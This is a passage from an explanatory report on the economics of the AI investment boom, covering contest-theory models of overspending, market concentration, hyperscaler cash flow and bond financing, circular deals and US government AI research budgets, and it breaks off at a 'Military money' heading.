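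Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a much lower figure in 2024 by starting from the tasks AI can do instead of from what companies spend. Wachter and Wachter report his estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning output from the same labor and capital, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Their own figure of 5 points isn't directly comparable because it includes the output of all the extra equipment. With equipment held fixed, output in their AI sector rises by 93%, which adds about 2.9% to GDP. That is still about four times Acemoglu's estimate, a gap far too wide for measurement to explain. His estimate predates most of the AI systems now on sale, but Wachter and Wachter note that newer studies of the same kind also come out well below theirs.

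### Whether customers profit

Jessica Wachter's rule of thumb for investors is that the companies' earnings have to rise by roughly as much as productivity. She thinks this is achievable, since individual companies have often grown that much, but she calls it unusual for many large companies to do so at once. Earnings growth also depends on customers continuing to pay, which they will do only if AI is worth the money to them.

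So far, most businesses don't report that AI has affected their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. A company can benefit from AI without seeing it in its profits, for instance if competition forces it to pass the savings on to its customers. But a finance department looking for cuts can easily question spending that has no visible return.

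Adoption is also slower than cloud revenue growth suggests. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same US Census question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using it by about 2031. But the share of firms using AI is a poor guide to spending, because it counts a bank with 100,000 employees the same as a bakery. Cloud revenue can double even if few new firms adopt AI, as long as existing customers use much more of it. For example, Fortune 500 companies' spending on Amazon's service for running AI models grew nearly sevenfold in a year.

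Evidence that AI is already replacing paid work is mixed. Employers blamed AI for about 40% of layoffs in May 2026, compared with 4.5% in all of 2025, according to Windfall Trust. But employers may blame AI to avoid admitting that sales are weak, and economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal split almost evenly on whether AI was reducing employment.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, May 2026) concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. In their view, the big infrastructure companies have solid revenue, while prices are more fragile for private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centers. This division is slightly too simple, because the infrastructure companies depend on the developers for some of their largest orders.

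The optimists could be right about the technology even if adoption is slow. Electricity took about 40 years to spread from the power industry to the rest of the American economy, and the fiber-optic cables of the 1990s were widely used after the companies that laid them had lost their money. Cables remain usable for decades, but if the chips bought in 2026 last four to six years, companies will have to earn their return on them by 2032 at the latest.

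## Does rivalry make companies overspend?

A company can earn a good return on its own spending while its industry as a whole spends too much. This happens when part of each company's gain is another company's loss. Economists study this problem with contest theory, which deals with competitions where everyone spends money or effort but only one or a few win a prize. In an election, for example, the losing candidate doesn't get the advertising money back.

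### A fight over a fixed prize

Suppose the AI market will bring $800 billion of profit to whichever firm wins it, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the industry spends. A firm that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *y* then expects to make, in billions,

800 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

If two firms each spend $100 billion, both have an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $300 billion. If one raises its spending to about $183 billion while the other stays at $100 billion, its chance of winning rises to 65%. Its expected profit rises by $34 billion, to $334 billion, while its rival's falls by $117 billion, to $183 billion. The rival's loss is an externality, a cost that falls on somebody else, so the firm has no reason to count it when deciding how much to spend.

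The rival then has its own reason to spend more, and both keep going until another dollar of spending brings in only a dollar of expected winnings. For a prize *V*, an extra dollar brings in *Vy* / (*x* + *y*)² dollars. Setting this equal to 1 for *n* identical firms, so that *y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, gives what each firm spends:

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*²

With a prize of $800 billion, the results in billions of dollars are:

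| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to keep | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | 150 | 600 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 | 72 | 720 | 8 | 80 |

Increasing the number of firms from two to four raises total spending from $400 billion to $600 billion, even though the prize is the same. Each firm spends less than before, so a smaller budget at one company does not show that rivalry has eased.

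The result also holds if the firms divide the market in proportion to their spending. The formula is the same, with a share of the prize replacing the chance of winning it. How much the firms spend depends on how strongly a firm's share responds to its spending. In the standard extension of the model, halving that response halves every firm's spending.

The model's obvious weakness is that spending in it produces nothing. A firm without rivals could spend a token amount and collect the whole $800 billion. That is clearly wrong for data centers, because a company has to build them before it can sell anything.

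### When spending makes the prize bigger

In a more realistic version, the prize grows with total spending, but more slowly as spending rises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prize in billions of dollars is 40 times the square root of total spending in billions. Spending $400 billion then creates a prize of $800 billion. Beyond that point, each extra dollar adds less than a dollar to the prize, so a firm without rivals would stop there. Firms with rivals spend more, because an extra dollar also wins them a larger share of the prize. With *n* firms, total spending is $400 billion × ((2*n* − 1)/*n*)².

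| Firms | Total spending | Prize | Total kept | Total kept if the prize turns out half as big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,200 | 300 | −300 |
| 4 | 1,225 | 1,400 | 175 | −525 |

Two firms spend 2.25 times as much as one firm would, and four spend about three times as much. They build a bigger market, but it costs them more than they earn from it. The prize includes only what the firms earn, so the extra spending may still be good for society if their customers benefit too.

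### The BIS model of the AI boom

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the companies building AI. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published it in July as a working paper, so its conclusions are not the bank's official view. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions and get a head start by committing money early, which they can finance with debt or circular deals. The paper uses company accounts and disclosed deals to estimate the size of the effects.

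In the model, companies invest about 1.5 times as much as the technology's benefits to society would justify. *The AI investment race* describes this baseline as conservative. If demand is less elastic, the figure rises to about three times.

Elasticity measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. If a 10% price cut raises sales by much more than 10%, new capacity increases the industry's total revenue. If customers barely respond, new capacity mostly lowers prices, and total revenue hardly grows. The firms are then competing for a nearly fixed sum, which is probably why the model shows more waste in that case.

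The four biggest spenders plan roughly $730 billion of capital spending for 2026. If that were 1.5 times the efficient level, about $240 billion of it would be excess. If it were three times, the efficient level would be about $240 billion, slightly less than the four spent in 2024. These figures only illustrate the ratios, because not all of that spending is for AI.

It isn't clear which ratio is closer to the truth. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. It compared daily prices for the same model from different sellers and found an elasticity just above one. At exactly one, a price cut leaves revenue unchanged, which would suggest the more wasteful case. But the study measured customers' responses within days, and a business may need a year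 to build a product around cheaper AI.

Over a longer period, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimated that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, and sellers charge by the token.) Some of this growth came from better models and from OpenRouter's own popularity, so lower prices don't explain all of it.

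### Why bigger booms end in deeper busts

A company that waits a year before building learns more about demand, but a rival may have signed up its customers by then. In the BIS model, this risk pushes companies to commit before they know how productive AI will be, which makes a bust more likely. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* warns that shortages of chips or electricity may also lead companies to commit early, by signing long supply contracts that still bind them if demand disappoints.

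The last column of the invented example shows why a bigger boom does more damage. Firms learn what their revenue will be only after they have spent the money. If it turns out to be half what they expected, a single firm that spent $400 billion breaks even, while four firms that spent $1,225 billion lose a combined $525 billion.

Selling the equipment wouldn't recover much money, because AI chips are specialized and the companies most likely to want them are rivals that would be short of money at the same time. Firms with a lot of debt may have to sell anyway, which drives the price down further. In the BIS model, these losses grow with debt, and trouble at one firm can spread to others that own part of it or depend on its orders.

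The annual report used the same model to estimate the industry's surplus (revenue minus capex and debt payments) if total AI capex between 2025 and 2030 is $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. The surplus shrinks as capex rises, and could become negative in a bad scenario. That scenario combines a 50% drop in productivity with partners pulling out of some deals and firms selling assets cheaply to pay debts, according to notes in the chapter on AI investment, BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026). Because the working paper and the annual report share a model, they count as one piece of evidence.

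Past booms provide some separate support. The BIS points to the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, the late 1920s and the dot-com years, all of which began with a real technical advance and ended in recession. But because this list includes only booms that ended badly, it can't show how often booms end that way.

The finding that companies overinvest follows fairly directly from assuming that they compete for a few dominant positions. The figure of 1.5 is much less certain because it depends on how productive AI turns out to be, which nobody knows yet.

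### Spending to avoid a loss

The largest companies also have existing businesses to protect. People may ask a chatbot instead of searching Google, and advertisers may leave Meta for a company whose AI finds buyers more cheaply. Cloud customers who switch to a rival for its AI may move their databases there too.

A loss like this can make firms spend even when they don't expect to come out ahead. In the earlier contest, two firms competed for a fixed prize of $800 billion. If the loser also loses $400 billion from its existing business, winning is worth $1,200 billion more than losing, so each firm spends $300 billion instead of $200 billion. Each has an even chance of gaining $800 billion or losing $400 billion, an average gain of $200 billion. After subtracting its spending, each firm expects to be $100 billion worse off than if AI had never come along. Yet neither drops out, because a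 firm that did would lose $400 billion for certain.

In this example, a firm that expects an overall loss spends more than one that expects a profit, so someone using Wachter and Wachter's calculation could attribute spending to optimism when fear caused it.

Executives have described the choice in similar terms. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He added that Google could find other uses for any infrastructure it didn't need. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly. He said that would leave Meta unprepared if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) came sooner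 than the company had planned for.

Both men may well be right about their own companies. But Pichai's reassurance is strongest if only one company overbuilds. If all the hyperscalers have spare capacity at once, they will have to rent it out cheaply, and Meta has less of a rental business to fall back on.

By October 2026, Amazon and Microsoft were stressing unmet demand instead. Executives can hold both views, but it's easier to tell shareholders that customers are waiting than that they are spending out of fear.

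The fear has some basis, as the slowing growth of Google's search revenue suggests. Economic theory also suggests that established companies will often outbid newcomers for a new technology. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in a 1982 paper that *The AI investment race* cites. A monopolist that lets a newcomer in loses its monopoly profit, while the newcomer gains only a share of a more competitive and less profitable market. The monopolist is therefore willing to pay more for the patent than the newcomer is.

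### Do winners take most?

In 2023 there were good reasons to expect a few firms to dominate. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal, but running it for one more customer costs little. If a model costs $1 billion to train, the training cost per customer is $1,000 with a million customers and $10 with a hundred million. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition only among less capable models.

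Anthropic's accounts still fit that description. Training, research and the company's own use of its models take more than twice as much compute as serving paying customers, and a larger competitor could spread the research cost over more customers.

Customers are also slow to leave. According to Taboga, a business that switched would have to rebuild things such as saved conversations, connections to other software and tests written for a particular model. Developers can learn from their users' corrections, which a rival can't easily buy.

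This loyalty was visible in the OpenRouter data in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet made up less than 30% of use. About half of businesses used a single model in a given month, and most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens done with OpenRouter, also found that large price differences changed demand surprisingly little.

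But customer loyalty didn't keep any one company on top. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model usually held its place for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measures market concentration with a standard index that sums the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is roughly like going from two equal-sized firms to five.

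By July 2026, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, down from 64% in January 2025, according to Taboga. Their use still grew nearly fortyfold because the whole market grew so quickly. Their share of revenue may also have been larger than their share of traffic. Taboga cites research that found closed models cost about six times as much as open ones in 2025. If the same ratio held between the four companies' closed models and everything else, 23% of the tokens would bring in about 64% of the money. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, and a bank that has built its software around one supplier would probably switch more slowly.

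Falling prices weaken the case for a lasting winner, though less than the largest price drops suggest. According to Demirer and colleagues, a model as good as the best of 2023 now costs about a thousandth of what it did then. But the average price customers pay per token has stayed about the same, because many of them move up to better models. Du also found no steady fall in the price of flagship models. A company with the best model can therefore charge a high price for it, but only until competitors catch up. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the think tank oiip, reports that open models repeatedly catch up within months.

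Copying a rival's model also has limits. A model trained on a rival's answers doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes, and Taboga points out that these add up over long tasks. If the model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

Investors seem to think that owning a good model isn't enough. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, in July 2026, shares in its Chinese rivals Z.ai and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%. Alphabet's fell by 6.5% and Microsoft's by 0.5%. Taboga attributes the smaller falls to the larger companies' cloud services, software and millions of existing customers, whereas Z.ai and MiniMax mainly sell models. Other news also moved markets that week, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so the comparison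 is only suggestive.

A permanent monopoly in models therefore looks unlikely, but a small group of large companies could still keep most of the profit because they own the data centers and already have the customers. Contest theory would predict overspending in such a market if companies could win share from each other by spending more. The evidence that they can is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly took customers from older Sonnet models, and that successful models from Google and xAI didn't immediately take customers from anyone else. While the market is growing this fast, much of what companies spend on models may be bringing in new business rather than taking existing customers from rivals.

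### Could companies be spending too little?

Some economists would worry instead that companies spend too little. AI developers decide how much to build based on their own revenue, which doesn't include all the benefit to their customers. If a business pays $2,000 a year for an AI tool that saves it $10,000, the developer receives none of the other $8,000.

In the example with a growing prize, suppose that for every dollar the firms earn, their customers gain a dollar beyond what they pay. The best level of total spending for society then rises from $400 billion to $1,600 billion, so even the $1,225 billion that four rivals spend would be too little. Two firms go from spending too much to spending too little once customers gain more than 50 cents for each dollar of the firms' revenue. For four firms, the threshold is 75 cents.

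Customers' real gains could easily be that large. The BIS reports that studies of individual tasks often find time savings of 20% to 50%, and when competition drives prices down, customers keep more of the benefit. But a saving for one company isn't always a gain for society. If an employer replaces a worker with AI, society gains only when the worker does something else useful, or when the AI does the job better.

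Competition can also cause losses that companies don't take into account. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) argues that developers replace each other's models before customers have got full use out of them, and that several companies pay for the same research. A developer counts all the revenue from its new model as a gain, even when some of it previously went to a rival's older model.

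Present shortages suggest that companies haven't overbuilt. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve them all. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later, even though DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had led investors to fear that AI would need fewer chips. However, a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence that data centers opening in 2028 will be needed. If every company responds to the same shortage by ordering more capacity, they can all end up with too much.

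Overbuilding can also leave useful infrastructure behind. Servers that looked excessive in 2001 had become essential by 2005, according to a Taipei Times (2026) commentary on the dot-com crash. Since chips don't last as long as cables, an AI overbuild would leave mainly buildings and power connections. Customers could still gain from several years of cheap computing, even if the companies that paid for it never got their money back.

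## How is the spending financed, and what if the money runs short?

Big technology companies used to pay for their data centers from what their businesses earned, but most of the biggest spenders no longer can. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua. They cover the difference with bonds, new shares and savings, so how fast they build now depends partly on what lenders and shareholders think of AI.

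### Why profitable companies need outside money

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. The table shows it for the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Cash from operations | Cash capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 42.3 | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
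| Microsoft | about 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |

Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and Meta's come from *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (TradingCenter.it, 2026). Amazon's and Microsoft's free cash flow figures come from Finance.ua, and their cash from operations is free cash flow plus capital spending. Microsoft's spending here excludes leased equipment. If it had paid cash for that equipment, it would still have had almost $13 billion left.

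Other reports put Amazon's shortfall at $42.4 billion. That figure comes from Amazon's own release, but it covers the twelve months to September, and nearly four fifths of the shortfall arose in the last three months. Amazon has recovered from a shortfall before. Its free cash flow was −$23.5 billion in the twelve months to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), but had risen to $14.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2025.

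A profitable company can run short of cash because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the quarter but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit. The $43 billion difference will reduce its profits in later years.

Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from two unusual payments during the quarter, a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion for inventory it is building up to sell its own AI chips. Without them, it would have come within $1 billion of breaking even. But its free cash flow had already been −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first negative figure in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Bank of America expects the problem to grow, forecasting that the hyperscalers' capital spending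 could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short, LaC News24 (2026) reports.

### Bonds, loans and new shares

Most of the outside money comes from bonds. The hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of them in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), which covers a wider group of AI companies, shows bond sales rising from $79 billion in 2023 to $243 billion in 2025.

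Most of the hyperscalers' bonds run for more than five years, so in a panic the companies wouldn't have to find new lenders right away. But a ten-year bond will outlast the chips it paid for, so a company may still owe money on servers it has scrapped.

Smaller companies borrow more from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly and keep the loans until borrowers repay them. These funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. They also found that AI borrowers paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers.

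Aldasoro and colleagues see a contradiction, because share prices imply that AI companies will do extraordinarily well while loan rates imply that they are ordinary risks. They conclude that either lenders underestimate the danger or shareholders overestimate the profits. This doesn't quite follow, because the typical borrower is probably much smaller than the companies whose shares had soared. The average AI loan was $169 million.

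The same bulletin describes selling shares as unlikely to be a quick or cheap way to raise money. Alphabet nonetheless raised $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, along with $28.7 billion from bonds, and stopped buying back its own shares, which it had still been doing a year earlier. It raised more than four times its shortfall and ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Alphabet appears to be preparing for much bigger bills, and Finance.ua reports that it planned to sell $85 billion of securities.

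Meta is creating a class of non-voting shares, which will start trading in January 2027. Shareholders will get one free for each share they own, in effect a two-for-one split, according to *Meta Aktie* (2026). The free shares raise no money, but once they are trading, Meta can sell more non-voting shares without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, as *Meta-Aktie* (2026) explains.

AI developers are turning to the stock market too. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, after Z.ai and MiniMax, and Anthropic filed to do the same in October. A listing gives a developer access to many more investors, but the developer then has to report its results every quarter to shareholders who can sell the same day.

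### Borrowing through a separate company

A company can also get a data center without borrowing the money itself. Suppose a technology company wants a $10 billion data center. It sets up a separate company with an investment firm and puts in $0.4 billion, while the investment firm puts in $1.6 billion. The separate company borrows the other $8 billion and builds the data center. The technology company agrees to rent it for 15 years at $1.1 billion a year. If the interest rate is 7%, about $0.88 billion of each year's rent goes to the lenders, and the owners share the rest.

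The technology company has spent $0.4 billion instead of $10 billion, and the separate company owes the $8 billion. But the technology company has promised to pay $16.5 billion in rent, which may be as hard to escape as a loan. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing".

Meta's data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which keep about $33 billion out of its capital spending, work in a similar way.

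Who bears the risk depends on the contract. If the technology company can leave after a few years, the lenders may end up with an empty building. They often ask for a guarantee, which moves the risk back to the technology company. Alphabet has promised up to $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, according to its quarterly filing, which Rijo (2026) examines in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Alphabet has to pay if the tenants of those data centers can't.

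These guarantees don't appear in Alphabet's capital spending, and they may never cost it anything. But tenants are most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, and Alphabet's own data centers would also be losing customers. Alphabet could pay the full amount from its savings. The private credit funds and insurers that hold much of this debt might have smaller reserves, and banks also lend to the separate companies, so losses could spread to lenders that never chose to invest in AI.

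### Suppliers that fund their customers

Circular financing, like Amazon's investment in its own customer Anthropic, can make a supplier's accounts look healthier than its cash position. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and a $7 billion profit. It also owns a stake in the developer, but it has $3 billion less cash than before.

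That stake may be worth far more than $10 billion if the developer finds enough customers. If the developer fails, the chip maker has in effect given away chips that cost it $3 billion. Its shareholders could lose much more, because they may have valued the company as though sales of $10 billion a year would continue.

Alphabet's filing describes one such arrangement. Google holds a minority stake in Crux AI, a joint venture that has signed a $16.8 billion contract with Google. Any money Google invests in Crux AI can come back to it as revenue, although Google's partners presumably supply most of the investment. The contract makes up about 3% of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog, so by itself it makes little difference to Alphabet's prospects.

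Finance.ua reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with the support of the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. If the chip makers buy some of these securities, they will be helping one of their biggest customers pay them.

Stakes in customers also affect reported profits. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, including a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. That gain was almost twice the $27.5 billion Amazon earned from its operations, and it brought in no cash unless Amazon sold shares. Such gains can also reverse. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, partly because its stake in SpaceX fell in value.

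In May 2026, Wang and Chen wrote that AI would start to resemble a credit-driven bubble if capital spending came to rely heavily on debt or if circular deals became large. The five companies' bond sales suggest that the reliance on debt is growing. The size of the circular deals is harder to determine because companies don't report them under a single heading.

### Do investors slow the spending?

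Shareholders reacted badly to the October results. Finance.ua puts the combined loss of market value at almost $900 billion. Alphabet's shares closed 12.64% lower on October 29, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026), and the company lost an estimated $480 billion to $511 billion in value that day. Meta fell by more than 7% after its results, and Amazon fell by 7% in after-hours trading. Microsoft, the only one of these companies with positive free cash flow, rose by more than 5% after hours, but LaC News24 reports that its shares were roughly unchanged once regular trading resumed.

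Alphabet's shares fell the most, even though Amazon had by far the largest shortfall in funding its own spending. Alphabet had also missed profit forecasts and reported slower growth in search, while Amazon gave a cautious forecast for the holiday season and Meta took a $9.89 billion legal charge. Investors were clearly worried about spending, but we can't tell from the share prices how much.

So far the worry hasn't led anyone to cut planned spending. Amazon kept its $220 billion forecast for 2026, as D'Innocenzio reports, and Alphabet still expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Meta's shares fell after results in which it raised its forecast, according to finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026). Microsoft lowered its forecast because suppliers were late. It also offered voluntary departures to about 60,000 employees, which suggests that a company under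 pressure may cut staff before it cuts data centers.

A lower share price makes raising money more expensive, but the effect is small for a company as large as Alphabet. Raising $85 billion at the October 29 closing price would take about 299 million new shares, compared with 262 million at the previous day's price. The extra 37 million shares equal only 0.3% of Alphabet's roughly 12.3 billion shares.

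Shareholders can also push for change by voting, but not at Meta, where Zuckerberg has control and the new shares carry no votes. Not all shareholders want less spending. According to CNA, investors fear both that Alphabet will overspend and that it will fall behind if it spends too little.

Spending would slow much more if investors stopped supplying money. One investment officer told CNA that a $300 billion spending forecast from Alphabet for 2027 could scare investors. As of autumn 2026, though, the companies could still raise money easily. In nine months, the five companies had sold bonds worth more than the shortfall Bank of America forecasts for 2027, although some of those bonds may have replaced older ones.

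### What fixed bills do to a developer

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and its contracts will cost $70.7 billion in the coming year. At that rate, the money would cover the contracts for almost two years with no revenue, not counting wages and other costs. After that, Anthropic would depend on revenue or new investors.

Fixed data center bills make delays expensive. A developer that delays a model by three months to test it loses three months of that model's sales, and it can't offset the loss by using fewer data centers if it has to pay for them anyway.

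The pressure can become much worse close to bankruptcy. Suppose a developer owes $50 billion. If it finishes its tests before releasing a model, it will certainly have $45 billion, so the lenders get everything and the owners get nothing. If it releases the model early, it has an even chance of ending up with $60 billion or $20 billion. The average is lower, at $40 billion, but the owners have an even chance of keeping $10 billion, while the lenders bear the loss if the gamble fails. Owners who care only about money would choose the early release.

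This reasoning is standard in corporate finance, but whether it describes AI developers is still conjecture. There is better evidence that companies look harder for revenue when investors get impatient. After greater use of AI Mode, its chatbot version of search, slowed the growth of search advertising, Alphabet said it would bring advertising in AI Mode to more countries. But financial pressure didn't force a wide release of Gemini 4 Carbon, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. Alphabet announced the model on the day it reported its second negative quarter, and said it would first offer it only to a group of trusted defenders. With $265.1 billion in reserve, Alphabet can wait, but a developer with large bills and few savings may not be able to.

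### Who would survive a shortage of money?

If investors stopped lending and buying shares, Microsoft could keep spending at its present pace. Alphabet's savings could cover a shortfall like the third quarter's for about seven years. SpaceX would probably have to change its plans sooner, because it intends to more than triple its investment in 2027. Developers without another profitable business would also be in trouble once their savings ran out, as would data center owners that had borrowed against rent from a single tenant.

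Trouble at a large developer would quickly reach its suppliers. If Anthropic couldn't pay Amazon and Google, they would lose a major customer and their stakes in it would fall in value. They would have a strong reason to rescue Anthropic or buy it. The few companies that own both data centers and profitable older businesses could end up controlling frontier AI. Whether that would make AI safer depends on how the number of competitors affects their caution, which researchers have studied with formal models.

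A crash could also have the opposite effect, because researchers who lost their jobs might start new companies, and cheap secondhand computing would help them compete. The BIS model of the AI boom supports the idea that losses would spread from company to company, but it can't show who would own the best AI models afterwards.

Governments might step in as lenders, customers or part owners, especially if they consider a developer important to national security. This too is conjecture, but a wide crash would make intervention more likely. AI companies grew from 24% of the American stock market in 2022 to 40% in 2025, according to *AI and the global economy*, so a fall in their stock prices would hurt many households that don't think of themselves as AI investors.

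### What earlier crashes left behind

Investment can continue after share prices fall. British railway shares peaked in 1845, but spending on construction kept rising until 1847 because companies were finishing lines they had already started. AI companies have signed multi-year contracts, so new data centers could keep opening well after a crash.

When a company fails, someone usually buys its assets. Global Crossing, which had laid fiber-optic cables under several oceans, went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake in it for $250 million. An owner who pays that little can charge much lower prices. If an owner requires a 15% return and chips last four years, chips bought for $10 billion have to bring in about $3.5 billion a year after running costs. A buyer who got the same chips nearly new out of bankruptcy for $3 billion would need only about $1.05 billion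 a year.

Technology also kept advancing after investors lost money. Wang and Chen point out that search, online shopping and cloud computing became central to the economy even though investors had badly overpaid for many internet companies in the late 1990s. But Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than a percentage point on average after past investment booms, and most sharply after the dot-com boom.

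AI might not keep improving as smoothly after a crash, because chips become obsolete much sooner than railway lines or cables. Developers that still had money could buy computing cheaply for a few years, but if nobody resumed buying chips during that time, they would end up with less computing power than before.

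## How much do governments spend, and by what means?

The US government spends about $4 billion a year on AI research, which is less than Amazon's capital spending in an average week of the third quarter of 2026. It has much bigger plans for military AI, but Congress hasn't funded most of them. A lot of its support for AI companies comes through the tax system. China, Europe and the Gulf states rely more on state funds, and it's often hard to say how much of that money is public.

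### American research budgets

The fullest official count is the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which covers most federal agencies. Its tables add up to $3.9 billion for AI research in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025. (American fiscal years start the previous October, so fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025.)

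The National Institutes of Health spent the most, about $1.26 billion, much of it on handling medical data. The National Science Foundation spent about $890 million, military research agencies $855 million, and the Department of Energy $646 million.

This count is generous because it includes $1.8 billion for the AI-related parts of projects with another main purpose. But it leaves out spending by the intelligence agencies and what the government pays to use AI rather than study it.

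For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked for $2.8 billion, a third less than the year before. The National Science and Technology Council cautions that agencies usually spend more than the president requests, so the actual cut was probably smaller.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spent more on compute for its own work than the federal government spends on AI research in a year. The government says its research is meant to complement what companies do. It funds work such as public datasets and technical standards, which companies have little reason to pay for because their competitors would benefit too. A small budget can still be useful for that, but it can't fund the development of frontier models.

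The requests for fiscal 2027 include both increases and cuts. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, the National Science Foundation would spend $655 million on AI while its total budget fell by 55%. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and security flaws, would get $27 million, enough to cover about 13 hours of Anthropic's computing bill at its early 2026 rate.

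### The Genesis Mission

The administration's main civilian AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It is supposed to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data to AI systems, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

The Genesis Mission has an ambitious goal but little money of its own. Most of its funding comes out of the Department of Energy's ordinary budget, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by IFP, a Washington think tank. A 2025 law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. The department announced $320 million of investments in December 2025 and later invited researchers to compete for at least $293 million more, FedScoop reports.

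The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $1,969 million in AI spending for fiscal 2027, up from $889 million in fiscal 2026. But $1.2 billion of the 2027 total is for a new office that would pay for several AI supercomputers and also, the department says, work on quantum computing. Without the new office, the department's AI spending would fall to $769 million.

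The department wants to take even the $1.2 billion from funds that Congress had already approved for hydrogen projects, according to the American Institute of Physics. Congress may not agree. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the House's spending bill gave the new office nothing, although it gave the department's existing science office $1.39 billion more than the president had requested.

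### Military money

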